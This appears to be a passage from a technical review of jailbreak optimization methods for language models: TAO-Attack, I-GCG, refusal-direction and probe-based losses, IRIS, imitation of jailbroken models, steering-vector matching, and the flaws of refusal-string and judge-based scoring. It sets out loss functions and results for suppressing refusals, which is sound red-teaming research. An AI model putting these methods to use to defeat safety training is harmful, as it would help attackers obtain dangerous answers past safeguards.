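Xu and colleagues count an attack as successful only if the response contains no listed refusal phrase, GPT-4 Turbo classifies it as harmful and a human reviewer confirms the classification. By this test, TAO-Attack succeeded on 100% of requests from AdvBench, a set of harmful instructions, against Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Mistral-7B. GCG scored 98%, 54% and 92%, respectively. But I-GCG, a GCG variant by Jia, Pang and colleagues (2025) that predates TAO-Attack and has no refusal penalty, also scored 100% on all three models, so these results can't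 show which of the two attacks is better.

The researchers acknowledge this and add a harder comparison. In the first test, the search starts from a suffix already optimized on an easier request. In the second, both attacks start from the same fixed suffix and run for at most 1,000 search steps per request.

| Target model | I-GCG, success rate | I-GCG, average steps | TAO-Attack, success rate | TAO-Attack, average steps |
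|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 68% | 604 | 92% | 305 |
| Mistral-7B | 80% | 406 | 100% | 86 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 66 | 100% | 21 |

TAO-Attack's steps were slower, at 6.1 to 7.1 seconds compared with 5.7 for I-GCG, but not by enough to cancel out the saving. On 20 requests from HarmBench, TAO-Attack succeeded on 90% against Llama-2-7B-Chat, compared with 45% for I-GCG. On the larger Llama-2-13B-Chat, the gap narrowed to 67% versus 53%.

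The test somewhat favors attacks that avoid refusal phrases, because a response that apologizes and then provides the harmful content fails the phrase check before any judge reads it. I-GCG may lose some successes this way. The responses that passed are not affected, since a judge and a person also reviewed them.

A larger difficulty is that TAO-Attack and I-GCG differ in more than their penalties. TAO-Attack uses a new search rule that keeps the replacement tokens closest to the direction of steepest descent, then considers how far each would move. It changes one token per step, while I-GCG can change several. I-GCG's target opening also includes a statement that the answer is harmful, a technique Xu and colleagues call harmful guidance, whereas TAO-Attack uses a plain opening.

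Their ablation on Llama-2-7B-Chat removes or restores some of these parts. The last row comes from a separate experiment with the same set-up.

| Search rule | Target opening | Refusal and continuation penalties | Success rate | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Admits harm | None | 55% | 702 |
| New rule | Admits harm | None | 65% | 620 |
| New rule | Plain | Stage one | 100% | 261 |
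| New rule | Plain | Both stages | 100% | 243 |
| New rule | Admits harm | Both stages | 65% | 716 |

The row that adds the penalty also replaces the target, so the jump from 65% to 100% can't be attributed to the penalty alone. Xu and colleagues nonetheless read it as proof that penalizing refusals works better than engineering the target. When the last row restores the old target and keeps both penalties, the success rate is 65%, the same as without the penalties, and the search takes longer.

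The missing condition is the new search rule with a plain opening and no penalties. If it also reached about 100%, the change of target would explain the whole gain. If it stayed near 65%, the gain would be due to the penalty, at least with a plain opening. GCG scored 54% on Llama-2-7B-Chat in the main comparison and 55% in the ablation, where its target included the admission of harm. This weakly suggests that the admission does little to hinder an attack without penalties, which would favour the penalty as the explanation. But the searches probably started from different suffixes, and GCG's result may not apply to the new search rule.

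Xu and colleagues argue instead that making a model admit to harm conflicts with its safety training and makes the optimization harder. If they are right, dropping the admission should help even without a penalty on refusal text.

Adding the new search rule to I-GCG raised its success rate from 65% to 75%, so better search accounts for some of TAO-Attack's lead. Letting TAO-Attack change several tokens per step lowered its rate to 85%. Adding the second stage reduced the average number of steps from 261 to 243, but the success rate was already 100% without it, so its effect on pseudo-harmful answers remains largely untested. All the success rates in the ablation are multiples of five, which is consistent with a test set of 20 requests, so a five-point difference may be a single request.

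### Refusals outside the list

Both attacks require the attacker to know what a refusal looks like. A penalty on listed phrases can fail by moving the model to refusal phrases that are not on the list. Suppose a model starts with "I" (as in "I cannot") with probability 0.9, "Unfortunately" with probability 0.08 and "Sure" with probability 0.02. If a suffix lowers only the logit of "I" until its probability is almost zero, the other two stay in the same proportion and rise to 0.8 and 0.2. If only "I cannot" is on the list, the penalty falls from 2.30 to almost zero, but the model still refuses 80% of the time.

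The target-string term guards against this because it still rewards "Sure". It also helps to sample refusals from the target model, as Xu and colleagues do, so that the list contains the wording this model uses for this request. Their results support the claim that refusals take few forms. One sampled refusal gave too little coverage, but a few were enough on both Llama-2-7B-Chat and Vicuna-7B. With the largest set they tried, success on Llama-2 fell from 100% to 90%. However, they collected the refusals with random suffixes and don't update the list during the search, so it may miss phrasings that an optimized suffix draws out.

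Partial answers are harder to deal with because they need not contain any refusal. A model can comply with only the harmless half of a request, or answer too vaguely to be useful. Stage two of TAO-Attack is designed for this case, but it detects an evasion only after the model has produced it. The argument for listing what the model should not say is also weaker here, because harmless answers are as varied as harmful ones, even if refusals may be few.

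A list of English refusal phrases doesn't penalize a refusal in French or Korean. An attacker could translate the list or collect refusals in the language of the request. Either would probably work if models refuse as formulaically in other languages as in English, but AdvBench and HarmBench consist mainly of English requests, so the success rates above provide little evidence about refusals in other languages.

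A model that reasons before answering may write hundreds of tokens before it refuses, and its decision to refuse may be worded unlike any of its usual refusals. DSN's penalty covers only the first few positions, so it would act on the start of the reasoning. A phrase such as "I can't" may also occur in reasoning that ends in compliance, in which case the penalty would count against a successful suffix.

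Xu and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B, a newer model that can run with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, I-GCG needed an average of 49 steps and TAO-Attack needed 30. With reasoning on, they needed 92 and 79, but success rates still reached 90%. Suffix attacks can therefore work even when the model reasons, but I-GCG remained effective without a refusal penalty, so this test doesn't establish whether suppressing refusal text helps.

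## The case for objectives defined on internal refusal representations

The same internal signal may cause a model to refuse in both French and English, even though the two refusals share no phrases. A representation objective is a loss computed from activations, so it would need neither a list of refusal phrases nor a compliant opening. Cakar and colleagues argue that GCG's usual loss targets the symptom of a jailbreak, the output probabilities, rather than the mechanism, the refusal direction. Ablating this direction stops a model from refusing, so a suffix that suppresses it should do the same, whatever words the model then uses.

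Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering Safety Risks of Large Language Models through Concept Activation Vector*, object to target strings because a jailbroken model often answers in other words. Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, started from the puzzling observation that GCG suffixes optimized for a single request worked better, on average, across all 50 test requests than on the request they were optimized for. They suspect that some suffixes switch off a general refusal mechanism instead of forcing particular words.

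Averaging the direction over many requests should also reduce overfitting, because the quirks of single requests largely cancel out. If individual activations scatter around their group's mean with standard deviation σ, the difference between two means of 128 requests each has a standard deviation of σ × √(2/128), or σ/8. This makes the direction more stable, but the suffix can still overfit to the few training requests that the optimizer uses to choose it.

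The causal argument also has a gap, because ablation changes only one component of an activation, while a suffix changes many. Ablation experiments show that removing the refusal component makes a model comply, but not that a model will comply with any input whose refusal component is small. For example, a request too garbled for the model to understand might also have a small refusal component.

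Researchers have built losses on this idea by penalizing the refusal component, moving activations towards those of accepted requests, minimizing a classifier's score, or imitating a model that doesn't refuse.

### Penalizing the refusal component

Let h(l, p) be the activation at layer l and position p, and let r be the refusal direction, rescaled to length one. The refusal component is c(l, p) = h(l, p)·r. Cakar and colleagues compare five losses, where l\* and p\* are the layer and position that gave the best direction:

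| Scope | Loss |
|---|---|
| One site | c(l\*, p\*)² |
| One site, signed | c(l\*, p\*) |
| One layer | average of c(l\*, p)² over all positions |
| One token | average of c(l, p\*)² over all layers |
| Everywhere | average of c(l, p)² over all layers and positions |

Each loss corresponds to a hypothesis about where the model represents refusal. If a single site controlled refusal, for example, the one-site loss would be enough to suppress it. The loss with the widest scope reportedly worked best.

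All five losses use the same direction, even at layers where the difference in means would give a different one. Directional ablation, which applies one direction at every layer, is a precedent for this, but a small component along that direction may mean little at layers far from where it was computed.

The wider scopes include positions that the suffix can't affect. An activation depends only on its own token and earlier ones, so a suffix placed after the request leaves the activations at the request's tokens unchanged. The optimizer can change only the activations at the suffix and the chat-format tokens that follow it. With 20 suffix tokens and 5 format tokens, for example, four fifths of the adjustable terms belong to the suffix. The optimizer can then lower the average by picking suffix tokens whose activations carry little refusal, while the activations just before the answer hardly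 change.

Huang and colleagues combine a projection penalty with a likelihood term in a loss called IRIS:

IRIS loss = −(1 − β) log p(y | x) + β × sum of (h·r)²

The sum covers the residual-stream activations at the last input token, across all layers, and β sets the balance between the two terms. The target y is text that the model itself writes when the researchers ablate its refusal direction, rather than the usual stock opening. The likelihood term therefore rewards compliance in the model's own words. It also gives some protection against suffixes that lower the refusal component by making the request unintelligible, because the model is unlikely to answer a request it cannot interpret.

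One weakness of summing squares across layers is that layers with large activations dominate. The residual stream usually grows with depth, because every layer adds to it. A component of 2 in an early layer contributes 4 to the penalty and a component of 20 in a late layer contributes 400, even if the early layer has more effect on whether the model refuses.

### Squared, signed and cosine penalties

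A penalty can use the square of the refusal component, the component itself, or the cosine similarity between the activation and the direction. These choices can rank the same activations differently. Take a refusal direction of (1, 0) and four possible activations:

| Activation | Squared | Signed | Cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 9 | 3 | 0.60 |
| (0, 4) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (−3, 4) | 9 | −3 | −0.60 |
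| (3, 40) | 9 | 3 | 0.07 |

If the search starts at (3, 4), moving to (0, 4) lowers all three penalties. Moving to (−3, 4) instead leaves the squared penalty at its starting value, while the other two fall to their lowest values among the three points. Neither ranking is right in general. Ablation sets the component to zero, but harmless requests may have a positive or negative component on average, so the squared penalty can push activations to values that ordinary requests don't produce.

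Like the log-probability of a refusal phrase, the signed penalty has no lower limit, so the optimizer can keep lowering the loss on requests that the model already answers. Suppose four training requests have components of 3, 3, 3 and −9. The signed losses add up to zero, as they would if the suffix had removed the component from every request, while the squared losses add up to 108.

The cosine has a different loophole, because it falls when the activation grows in another direction, even if the refusal component stays the same. Between (3, 4) and (3, 40), the cosine falls from 0.60 to 0.07, but the refusal component is still 3. A gradient-guided search will tend to exploit this. At (3, 4), the slope of the cosine is 0.128 for the first coordinate and −0.096 for the second, so steepest descent adds 0.75 to the second coordinate for every 1 it subtracts from the first.

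This growth may still weaken refusal. Most transformers rescale an activation to a standard size before a layer's components use it, and after rescaling, (3, 40) has a smaller refusal component than (3, 4). But the growth may also obscure the request. A falling cosine can therefore mean either that the model has stopped representing refusal or that the rest of the activation has grown much larger, and a researcher has to measure the refusal component separately to find out which.

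### Moving towards accepted requests

Lin, He and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Jailbreak Attacks in LLMs*, reward movement towards the activations of requests that the model accepts. They recorded the last layer's activation at the last input token for 100 harmful and 100 harmless "anchor" prompts. They then used principal component analysis (PCA) to find the two directions along which these activations vary most, and projected everything onto that plane. If a is the centre of the harmless anchors in the plane and b is the centre of the harmful ones, the acceptance direction is

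e = (a − b) / |a − b|

and the attack maximizes

[g(x) − g(x₀)]·e

where g(x) is the projected activation of the current prompt and g(x₀) that of the prompt at the start of the search.

This objective is very close to the signed penalty. The starting point is a constant, so it does not affect which prompt scores best. The projection is linear, so the objective measures movement along one fixed direction in the full activation space. That direction is the negated difference in means, projected onto the plane. The projection can filter out noise if the anchors differ mainly in harmfulness.

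How clearly the activations separate harmful prompts from harmless ones depends on the model. On Llama-2-7B, the plane captured 50% of the variance in the anchors' activations, and 86% of that was variance between the harmful and harmless groups. On Gemma-7B, the difference between the groups accounted for only 8% of the variance in the full space. Lin and colleagues say this is because Gemma's developers did not explicitly align it. But Arditi and colleagues found a direction in Gemma 7B that induced refusals when they added it, and they took their directions from earlier layers, so the weak separation may instead be due to measuring at the last layer.

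Using the new objective in GCG's search raised the success rate on 520 AdvBench requests from 41.0% to 69.4% on Llama-2-7B, from 26.2% to 62.3% on Llama-2-13B and from 57.1% to 73.9% on Llama-3-8B. It helped much less in AutoDAN, an attack that uses a genetic algorithm to evolve hand-written jailbreak prompts. AutoDAN's success rate rose only from 13.1% to 15.0% on Llama-2-7B and fell from 59.8% to 46.2% on Gemma-7B. Lin and colleagues suggest that AutoDAN depends more on random variation than on minimizing its loss.

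They also found that optimizing the objective too far can change the meaning of the prompt, so that the model answers something unrelated. To limit this, they stop each search as soon as the HarmBench judge accepts a response, and do the same for the baseline attacks. The same judge scores the results, so a response it wrongly accepts ends the search and can count as a success.

Their measurements on Llama-2-7B show how loosely the objective tracks success. They averaged the distance to the harmless centre along the acceptance direction, which was 85.0 before any attack:

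| Search objective | Successful prompts | Failed prompts |
|---|---|---|
| GCG's target string | 45.5 | 72.6 |
| Acceptance direction | 24.8 | 32.6 |

Within each attack, successful prompts moved farther toward the harmless centre than failed ones, as Lin and colleagues had predicted. But the prompts that failed with the new objective ended up closer to that centre than the prompts that succeeded with the old one. Moving in this direction seems to help, but a prompt optimized directly for it can move that far and still get a refusal or a useless answer.

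### Scores from a trained probe

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations while the model's weights stay fixed. It can replace the difference in means as a measure of refusal, and it gives more weight to features that reliably separate harmful from harmless activations. Suppose the two groups differ by 2 on average along each of two uncorrelated features, but the variance within each group is 1 for the first feature and 4 for the second. The difference in means, (2, 2), weights the features equally. If the groups are normally distributed, the best linear classifier divides each difference by its variance, which gives (2, 0.5), or four times as much weight on the first feature.

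Xu, Huang and colleagues use a linear probe in their method, SCAV (Safety Concept Activation Vector). It estimates the probability that the model treats an instruction as malicious:

P(h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

where training sets w and b. On Vicuna and Llama-2, the probe classified more than 95% of test instructions correctly from about the tenth layer onwards.

The researchers first used the probe to edit activations directly. The shortest change that brings the probe's output down to a chosen level P₀ is a step along w of length

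[log(P₀ / (1 − P₀)) − b − w·h] / |w|

with a negative value meaning a step against w. Directional ablation sets the component to zero for every request, while this step is only as long as the probe says it needs to be.

For attacks through text, they search for a prompt that minimizes

P(h′) × |h′ − h|

where h is the last-layer activation for the request alone and h′ the activation with the attack prompt added. They include the distance to keep the responses coherent. Multiplying the two terms has an odd consequence, though. If the attack prompt didn't change the activation at all, the distance and therefore the loss would be zero, the best possible score for an attack that has done nothing. Real prompts always change the activation, but the bias remains. A prompt with P = 0.9 and a distance of 1 scores 0.9, which is better than the score of 1.0 for a prompt with P = 0.1 and a distance of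 10. The objective makes sense mainly when the search finds prompts with a probability so close to zero that the distance hardly matters.

SCAV still outperformed AutoDAN, which uses the same genetic search but optimizes for a target string. On 50 AdvBench requests to Llama-2-7B, GPT-4 rated 44% of the responses SCAV elicited as useful answers to the malicious request, compared with 14% for AutoDAN. On Llama-2-13B, the figures were 28% and 14%. Huang and colleagues found a smaller advantage on Llama-3, where SCAV succeeded on 4% of requests and AutoDAN on 2%.

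Using the same kind of probe to edit Llama-2-7B's activations produced useful answers to 92% of the AdvBench requests, more than twice SCAV's rate with text. So a probe can identify a vulnerability in the model's activations that a text search mostly fails to exploit.

Collu, Conte and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Before Decoding*, drop the distance and use a probe's score alone. Their attack is AutoDAN with a new way of ranking candidates:

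score = −P(refusal | activation at layer l)

Ranking a candidate by this score requires running only the layers up to l, while ranking by target-string likelihood requires running the whole model. The attack then generates full responses for the best-ranked candidates, and a judge checks whether any succeeded. A human reviewer agreed with the judge on 98 of 100 responses.

On the largest model they tested, Qwen-3.6-27B, the linear probes gave these results on 100 requests:

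| How the search ranks candidates | Success rate | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| No search, starting template only | 0% | n/a |
| Target-string likelihood | 89% | 17.4 |
| Probe at the first layer | 32% | 1.8 |
| Probe about a sixth of the way through | 82% | 4.8 |
| Probe halfway through | 73% | 8.2 |

The best linear probe cut the time per iteration by 72% and lowered the success rate by seven points. Total time could fall by less, since a search guided by a less informative score may need more iterations.

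On two smaller models, Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B, the probes roughly matched the target string, with success rates of 92% to 100% on Llama and 82% to 96% on Qwen. Collu and colleagues then reversed the score, so that the search kept the candidates the probe scored as most likely to cause a refusal. This should have ruined the attack if the probe were guiding the search, but the success rates were 90% to 99% on Llama and 89% to 92% on Qwen. In one configuration on Llama, the reversed score did better than the original, at 99% against 92%.

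On the small models, then, random rewording and repeated attempts explain nearly all of the success. Collu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion and argue that the probe matters more on the larger model. The results there suggest that the choice of score matters, because the same search succeeded on 32% of requests with a first-layer probe and 82% with a deeper one. But the researchers give no reversed results for that model, where the test would be most informative.

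It is also unclear whether these probes detect refusal. Collu and colleagues trained them to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, and did not label each request by whether the model refused it. A successful jailbreak is a harmful request that the model doesn't refuse, so a perfect detector of harmful requests would give every on-topic jailbreak a bad score, even the successful ones.

### Imitating a model that does not refuse

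An attacker can also avoid guessing how a compliant model behaves by making one and imitating it. *FLRT* (Thompson and Sklar, 2024) borrows the student-teacher setup from work on training one network to reproduce another's behaviour. The teacher is a copy of the model that no longer refuses. The student is the original model, whose weights stay fixed, so the search can change only its input text.

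The simplest version uses the teacher's response as the target string. A richer one compares the two models' probabilities for every possible next token, for example with the KL divergence:

loss = sum over t of KL(teacher's probabilities for token t, student's probabilities for token t)

Suppose the teacher begins its answer with "To" 60% of the time, "Here" 30% and "Sure" 10%. A suffix that makes the student do the same has a loss of zero at the first token. If the student instead refuses 90% of the time and divides the remaining 10% among the three words in the same proportions, the loss is log 10, or 2.30. The imitation loss penalizes only the student that refuses, while the standard loss penalizes both. It needs no list of refusal phrases, because any probability the student gives to a refusal is taken away from the words the teacher would use.

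Ben-Tov and Sharif tested both versions on Gemma-3-12B, changing one part of a base attack at a time. They optimized suffixes on 15 harmful instructions with three random seeds each, then scored every suffix on 100 other instructions. Using the text or token probabilities of a jailbroken copy raised the median score to more than 1.5 times that of the base attack, while adding a refusal-direction penalty raised it only slightly.

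That comparison covers only one model, but it is relevant to IRIS, which uses both a refusal penalty and a target written by an ablated model. Some of IRIS's advantage over GCG may come from the target. However, Huang and colleagues found that IRIS was only slightly weaker with a stock opening, so the two studies' results differ on how much the target contributes. The studies used different models and measures of success.

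### Matching a steering vector with text

Akar (2026), in *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation*, imitates an edited model at the level of activations. Akar computes a steering vector, meaning a vector for activation addition, from the difference in means, adds it while the model reads a plain request, and records the resulting activations t(l, p) at four layers and at the chat-format tokens before the answer. GCG's search then looks for a suffix that produces the same activations without any editing:

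loss = sum over l and p of |h(l, p) − t(l, p)|²

This loss counts differences in every direction, so it penalizes an attack that lowers the cosine only by enlarging the activation in directions other than refusal. If the plain request's activation is (3, 4) and the steered target is (0, 4), then staying at (3, 4) gives a loss of 9, while moving to (3, 40) gives 9 + 36² = 1,305. But the loss also penalizes differences unrelated to refusal, which a projection penalty would ignore.

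Akar tested two behaviours, answering in German and not refusing. The table shows how often each method produced the behaviour, with the HarmBench judge deciding whether a response to a harmful request counted:

| Behaviour and model | GCG with a target string | Suffix matched to the vector |
|---|---|---|
| German, Gemma-2-2B | 36.7% | 86.7% |
| German, Qwen3-1.7B | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Harmful answers, Gemma-2-2B | 13.6% | 27.3% |
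| Harmful answers, Qwen3-1.7B | 50.0% | 40.9% |

Matching the vector clearly worked for German, although the baseline used only one German opening and another might have done better. It showed no reliable advantage for harmful answers. In a test of 22 requests, there were six successes against three on Gemma and nine against eleven on Qwen.

The steering vector was part of the problem. When Akar added it directly to Gemma's activations, it produced German 90% of the time but harmful answers only 50% of the time. A suffix that imitates the vector can't be expected to do much better, and the suffixes found by the search did worse. A close match didn't guarantee success either. The loss fell by similar amounts for both behaviours, but the success rates were very different. Akar suggests that the refusal vector may have more to do with avoiding refusal phrases than with giving harmful answers.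 On both models, 90.9% of the responses from matched suffixes contained no listed refusal phrase.

Akar also compared this loss with the cosine loss of an earlier method, Subspace Rerouting (SSR):

SSR loss = sum over l of (−α(l) − cos(h(l), v(l)))²

where v(l) is the steering direction at layer l and α(l) sets the target cosine. On Gemma, with both methods reading the same token positions, SSR produced German answers 53.3% of the time, compared with 86.7% for matching whole activations. On harmful requests, none of SSR's responses contained a refusal phrase, but only 22.7% were harmful, compared with 27.3%. The German result favours matching the whole activation, while the other gap comes down to a single request.

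Text can produce only some activations, which is part of the difficulty. In a further test with a weaker German vector, Akar replaced the suffix's tokens with continuous vectors that need not correspond to any word. The success rate on Gemma rose from 53.3% to 96.7%. But when Akar swapped each continuous vector for the nearest real token, none of the answers were in German.

### Access, layers and data

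Computing the target-string loss requires only token probabilities, but computing a refusal component or a probe score requires the model's activations, and making a teacher usually requires the model's weights.

The attacker also has no dependable rule for choosing where in the model to measure refusal. Probe accuracy is a poor guide, because Collu and colleagues found that it was similar across the layers of each model, while success rates on Qwen-3.6-27B varied widely between them. Huang and colleagues tried refusal vectors from two layers and kept the one that gave better suffixes. Akar chose layers and positions by comparing the success rates of several combinations, and had to use a different position for Qwen3 because its chat format inserts an empty reasoning block before the answer.

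This tuning makes comparisons harder to interpret. If researchers try several layers for a representation objective but only one opening for the target-string baseline, some of the difference may come from the extra attempts. It would be fairer to give both methods the same number of trials and to choose the settings on requests that aren't used in the final evaluation.

The direction also depends on the examples used to compute it. If the harmful prompts are short commands and the harmless ones are long questions, the difference in means will mix harmfulness with length and format. The optimizer can then lower the loss by making a harmful command look like a long question. For this reason, Lin and colleagues used anchor sets that match in format and length. Collu and colleagues had a language model rewrite harmful and harmless prompts in each other's styles.

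Even with careful matching, researchers estimate these directions and probes on ordinary prompts, while an optimizer tries thousands of strange ones. A pattern that separates harmful from harmless requests in normal text may stop tracking refusal once the input contains a string that no person would write. Because the optimizer searches for inputs with a low loss, it is likely to find inputs where the measurement is wrong.

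## Does suppressing refusal produce harmful compliance?

The attacker wants an answer that a competent judge would call harmful, but a response can avoid every listed refusal phrase, and even appear to comply, without giving any harmful help. A string of random words contains none of the phrases. A response that announces a guide and then stops also contains none, and it appears to comply. A harmful answer can also contain a listed phrase, for example if it ends by warning that the activity is illegal.

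The distinction between not refusing and complying harmfully matters most for objectives that target only refusal. A penalty on the refusal direction doesn't specify what the model should write instead, whereas a target string at least restates the request.

### Activation-Guided GCG

Cakar and colleagues call their combination of GCG's search with a refusal-component loss Activation-Guided GCG. They ran each of their five losses, and the usual target-string loss, for 200 search steps on Llama-2-7B-Chat, using training requests from AdvBench. For each loss they took the suffix with the lowest value and tested it on held-out requests from Arditi and colleagues' dataset. They scored the responses by refusal-string matching, with the safety classifier LlamaGuard and with the HarmBench judge:

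| Condition | No refusal phrase | LlamaGuard: unsafe | HarmBench: harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suffix | 39% | 0% | 0% |
| GCG with a target string | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One token | 76% | 0% | 0% |
| One layer | 81% | 3% | 1% |
| One site, signed | 81% | 3% | 3% |
| One site | 84% | 6% | 4% |
| Everywhere | 91% | 9% | 1% |
| Directional ablation | 98% | 54% | 62% |

The everywhere loss scores 91% by string matching, close to directional ablation's 98%, but only 1% by the HarmBench judge, compared with 62% for directional ablation. The string test is easy to pass. Even with no attack (first row), it counts 39% of the responses as successes, though neither judge classifies any of them as harmful.

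Cakar and colleagues claim in their abstract that suppressing refusal everywhere works better than suppressing it at one site, and they take this as a sign that the model's safety representations are distributed. String matching and LlamaGuard support this ranking, but HarmBench reverses it. Even by string matching, widening the loss does not consistently help, since the one-layer and one-token losses cover more activations than the one-site loss but score lower. The results section is more cautious, suggesting that a wider loss may simply give the search a richer gradient.

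The HarmBench scores don't establish the opposite ranking either. On a test set of 100 requests, for example, scores of 1% and 4% would differ by only three responses. The paper's claim that activation losses are more sample-efficient than GCG has the same weakness, because it relies on the string-matching scores. After 200 steps, no suffix produced harmful answers to more than a few percent of requests, according to HarmBench.

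The paper also reports success rates for four sizes of Gemma 3: 100% with 270 million parameters, 57.7% with 1 billion, 33.6% with 4 billion and 0% with 12 billion. These runs used Soft-GCG, a faster search that replaces token swaps with gradually sharpened probabilities over the vocabulary. Its loss was based on a target string, so the runs don't test activation objectives at any size, although the abstract says larger models resist both activation-based and suffix-based attacks. Cakar and colleagues scored the runs only by string matching, and they note that the smallest model had become incoherent, so its 100% success rate isn't evidence of harmful answers.

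### Why so few answers were harmful

Overly strict judges can't account for the gap between 1% and 91%. HarmBench accepted 62% of the responses under ablation. This figure averages its acceptance rates for harmful and harmless answers, so the judge must accept at least 62% of the harmful ones unless it accepts harmless ones more often. If it is equally sensitive to answers obtained with a suffix, a score of 1% means that at most 0.01 / 0.62 = 1.6% of those answers were harmful.

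A second explanation is that the search was too short. In the TAO-Attack ablation, GCG needed about 700 steps on average against the same Llama-2 model, even though each suffix had to work on only one request. A single suffix that works on many requests is harder to find, and plain GCG's score of 0% suggests that 200 steps were not enough for the baseline. The activation losses might do better in a longer search. Lin and colleagues' acceptance-direction objective, which also ignores the output text, did far better on the same model, although they used the HarmBench judge to decide when to stop.

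The suffix may also lower the measured refusal component without having the same effect as ablation. Ablation continues to act as the model writes its response, while the activation losses cover only the request and the suffix. The model could still start refusing or drift off topic a few tokens into its answer, even if the loss on the input is low.

Finally, the suffix may have made the request hard to understand, so that the model wrote something incoherent or irrelevant. Combining the suffix with ablation would help distinguish this from the previous explanation. If the model still gave harmful answers about 62% of the time with both applied, the suffix had left the request intelligible but failed to remove refusal. If the rate fell close to zero, the suffix had probably obscured the request.

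### Failures without a refusal

Zhu and colleagues provide the kind of breakdown that would help here, though for GCG with its usual target string. They sorted the failures among their hand-labelled responses into direct refusals, incomplete answers and unfaithful answers, which are off topic, too vague or unrealistic. One response in the paper treats a request about planting a bomb as a question about gardening and gives advice on seeds and watering.

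The attack failed about 90% of the time on both Llama-2 and Gemma-2, but in different ways. Llama-2 gave unfaithful answers 24% of the time and never gave incomplete ones, so most of the failures were direct refusals. Gemma-2 rarely refused directly and almost always gave an incomplete or unfaithful answer. Counting only direct refusals as failures would therefore give a success rate of roughly 34% for Llama-2 and close to 100% for Gemma-2, instead of about 10% for both.

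The usual judges had a milder form of the same problem. They never counted a direct refusal as a success, but they often accepted incomplete and unfaithful answers. On Gemma-2, they reported a success rate of nearly 40% when the true rate was 10%. Zhu and colleagues suggest this is because developers built the judges around older models, whose responses were mostly either plain refusals or harmful. StrongREJECT, which scores answers from 0 to 1, was more accurate than the HarmBench and JailbreakBench judges, but it also accepted the gardening answer.

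### A compliant opening to a harmless answer

In some attacks, responses that do not refuse usually comply with the harmful request. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, found that prefilling the response with a standard compliant opening reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's refusal rate on harmful requests from 100% to 3%. Kwon then read a sample of 50 longer responses. Of the 48 that did not refuse, 45 contained coherent harmful content and two were deflections.

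Kwon also forced the model to begin its answers to harmful requests with an opening that was as compliant as the standard one but announced a poem. The model refused almost none of the requests, but it gave harmful procedural content in 0% of cases, compared with 47% for the standard opening. Refusal-string matching would have counted nearly all of the poem answers as successful jailbreaks.

This test is small, and it used forced openings on one small model, not suffixes. Its scoring rule looked for procedural content, which a poem is unlikely to contain, so a poem that glorified violence might have counted as harmless. But the test does separate getting past the refusal from committing the model to the harmful request, two effects that a standard opening combines. A refusal penalty achieves at most the first, which is a reason to keep a term in the objective that rewards answering the request,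 as DSN and IRIS do.

When Kwon disabled all of the model's attention layers, the model stopped producing refusal phrases but wrote the same gibberish for every prompt. String matching, which only checks for refusal phrases, would count every response as a successful jailbreak.

Kwon's results on the standard opening seem to conflict with those of Zhu and colleagues, whose attacks mostly failed even with a forced opening. But Zhu and colleagues tested larger and mostly more strongly aligned models, and their standard for success was stricter than Kwon's, which counted any coherent harmful content. Even the stricter standard doesn't measure real-world danger. Zhu and colleagues note that their improved attack never obtained materially harmful information that wasn't already on the internet.

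### How string matching and judges go wrong

Zhou and colleagues describe several errors in string matching. It wrongly counts a success when the model agrees and then changes the subject or repeats the opening over and over. It wrongly counts a failure when a harmful answer ends with a legal warning, or when the compliant opening repeats a word from the request that is also on the refusal list, such as "illegal". Checking only the first 32 tokens can miss a later refusal, while checking 512 can count a harmful answer as a failure because of a disclaimer near the end.

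The researchers also labelled 300 responses by hand and compared six automatic measures with the labels. One measure uses natural language inference (NLI), in which a model checks whether sentences contradict the request or each other. Another takes a majority vote of NLI, HarmBench and GPT-4. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the accuracy and two other summary scores in the paper. These scores imply that about 60% of the responses were harmful.

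| Measure | Accuracy | Harmful answers it accepts | Harmless answers it accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal-string matching | 74% | about 80% | about 35–40% |
| LlamaGuard | 60% | about 60% | about 40% |
| GPT-4 | 80% | about 95% | about 40% |
| HarmBench | 80% | about 90% | about 30% |
| NLI | 80% | about 70% | under 15% |
| Majority vote | 82% | about 90% | about 35% |

The best measure disagreed with the human labels almost 20% of the time. Automated judges also miss successful jailbreaks. HarmBench failed to flag about 10% of the harmful answers, and LlamaGuard about 40%. Kwon's automatic rule found procedural content in 36 responses, but manual reading raised the number of harmful responses to 45.

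With refusal-string matching only six points less accurate than HarmBench in this sample, it may seem odd that the two measures differ by 90 points on the everywhere loss. The reason is that accuracy depends on which responses a measure has to classify. Let π be the true share of harmful answers, s the share of these that the measure accepts, and f the share of harmless answers that it accepts. Then

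measured ASR = s × π + f × (1 − π)

If s and f are the same for two attacks, the measured rates will be wrong but will usually put the attacks in the right order. Suppressing refusal changes f, though. Suppose attack A gets harmful answers to 10% of requests and plain refusals to the rest, while attack B gets harmful answers to 5% and evasive chatter to the rest. String matching might accept 80% of the harmful answers in both cases, 5% of the plain refusals and 90% of the chatter. The measured rates are then:

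A: 0.80 × 0.10 + 0.05 × 0.90 = 12.5%

B: 0.80 × 0.05 + 0.90 × 0.95 = 89.5%

Attack B looks seven times as successful but is actually half as successful. This error is especially likely to inflate the measured success of an objective that directly reduces refusal phrases, because such an objective optimizes something close to the test. The same formula explains much of what happened on Gemma-2. With a true success rate of 10%, s = 0.9 and f = 0.3, the measured rate would be 36%.

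A large comparison of models suggests that string matching can still be useful for ranking them. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) scored responses from 79 models both by matching them against 30 refusal phrases and by using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. The average success rate was 51.3% by string matching and 22.6% by the judge. But the two measures ranked the models similarly, with a rank correlation of 0.87, and the researchers conclude that findings based on rankings are robust to the choice of measure.

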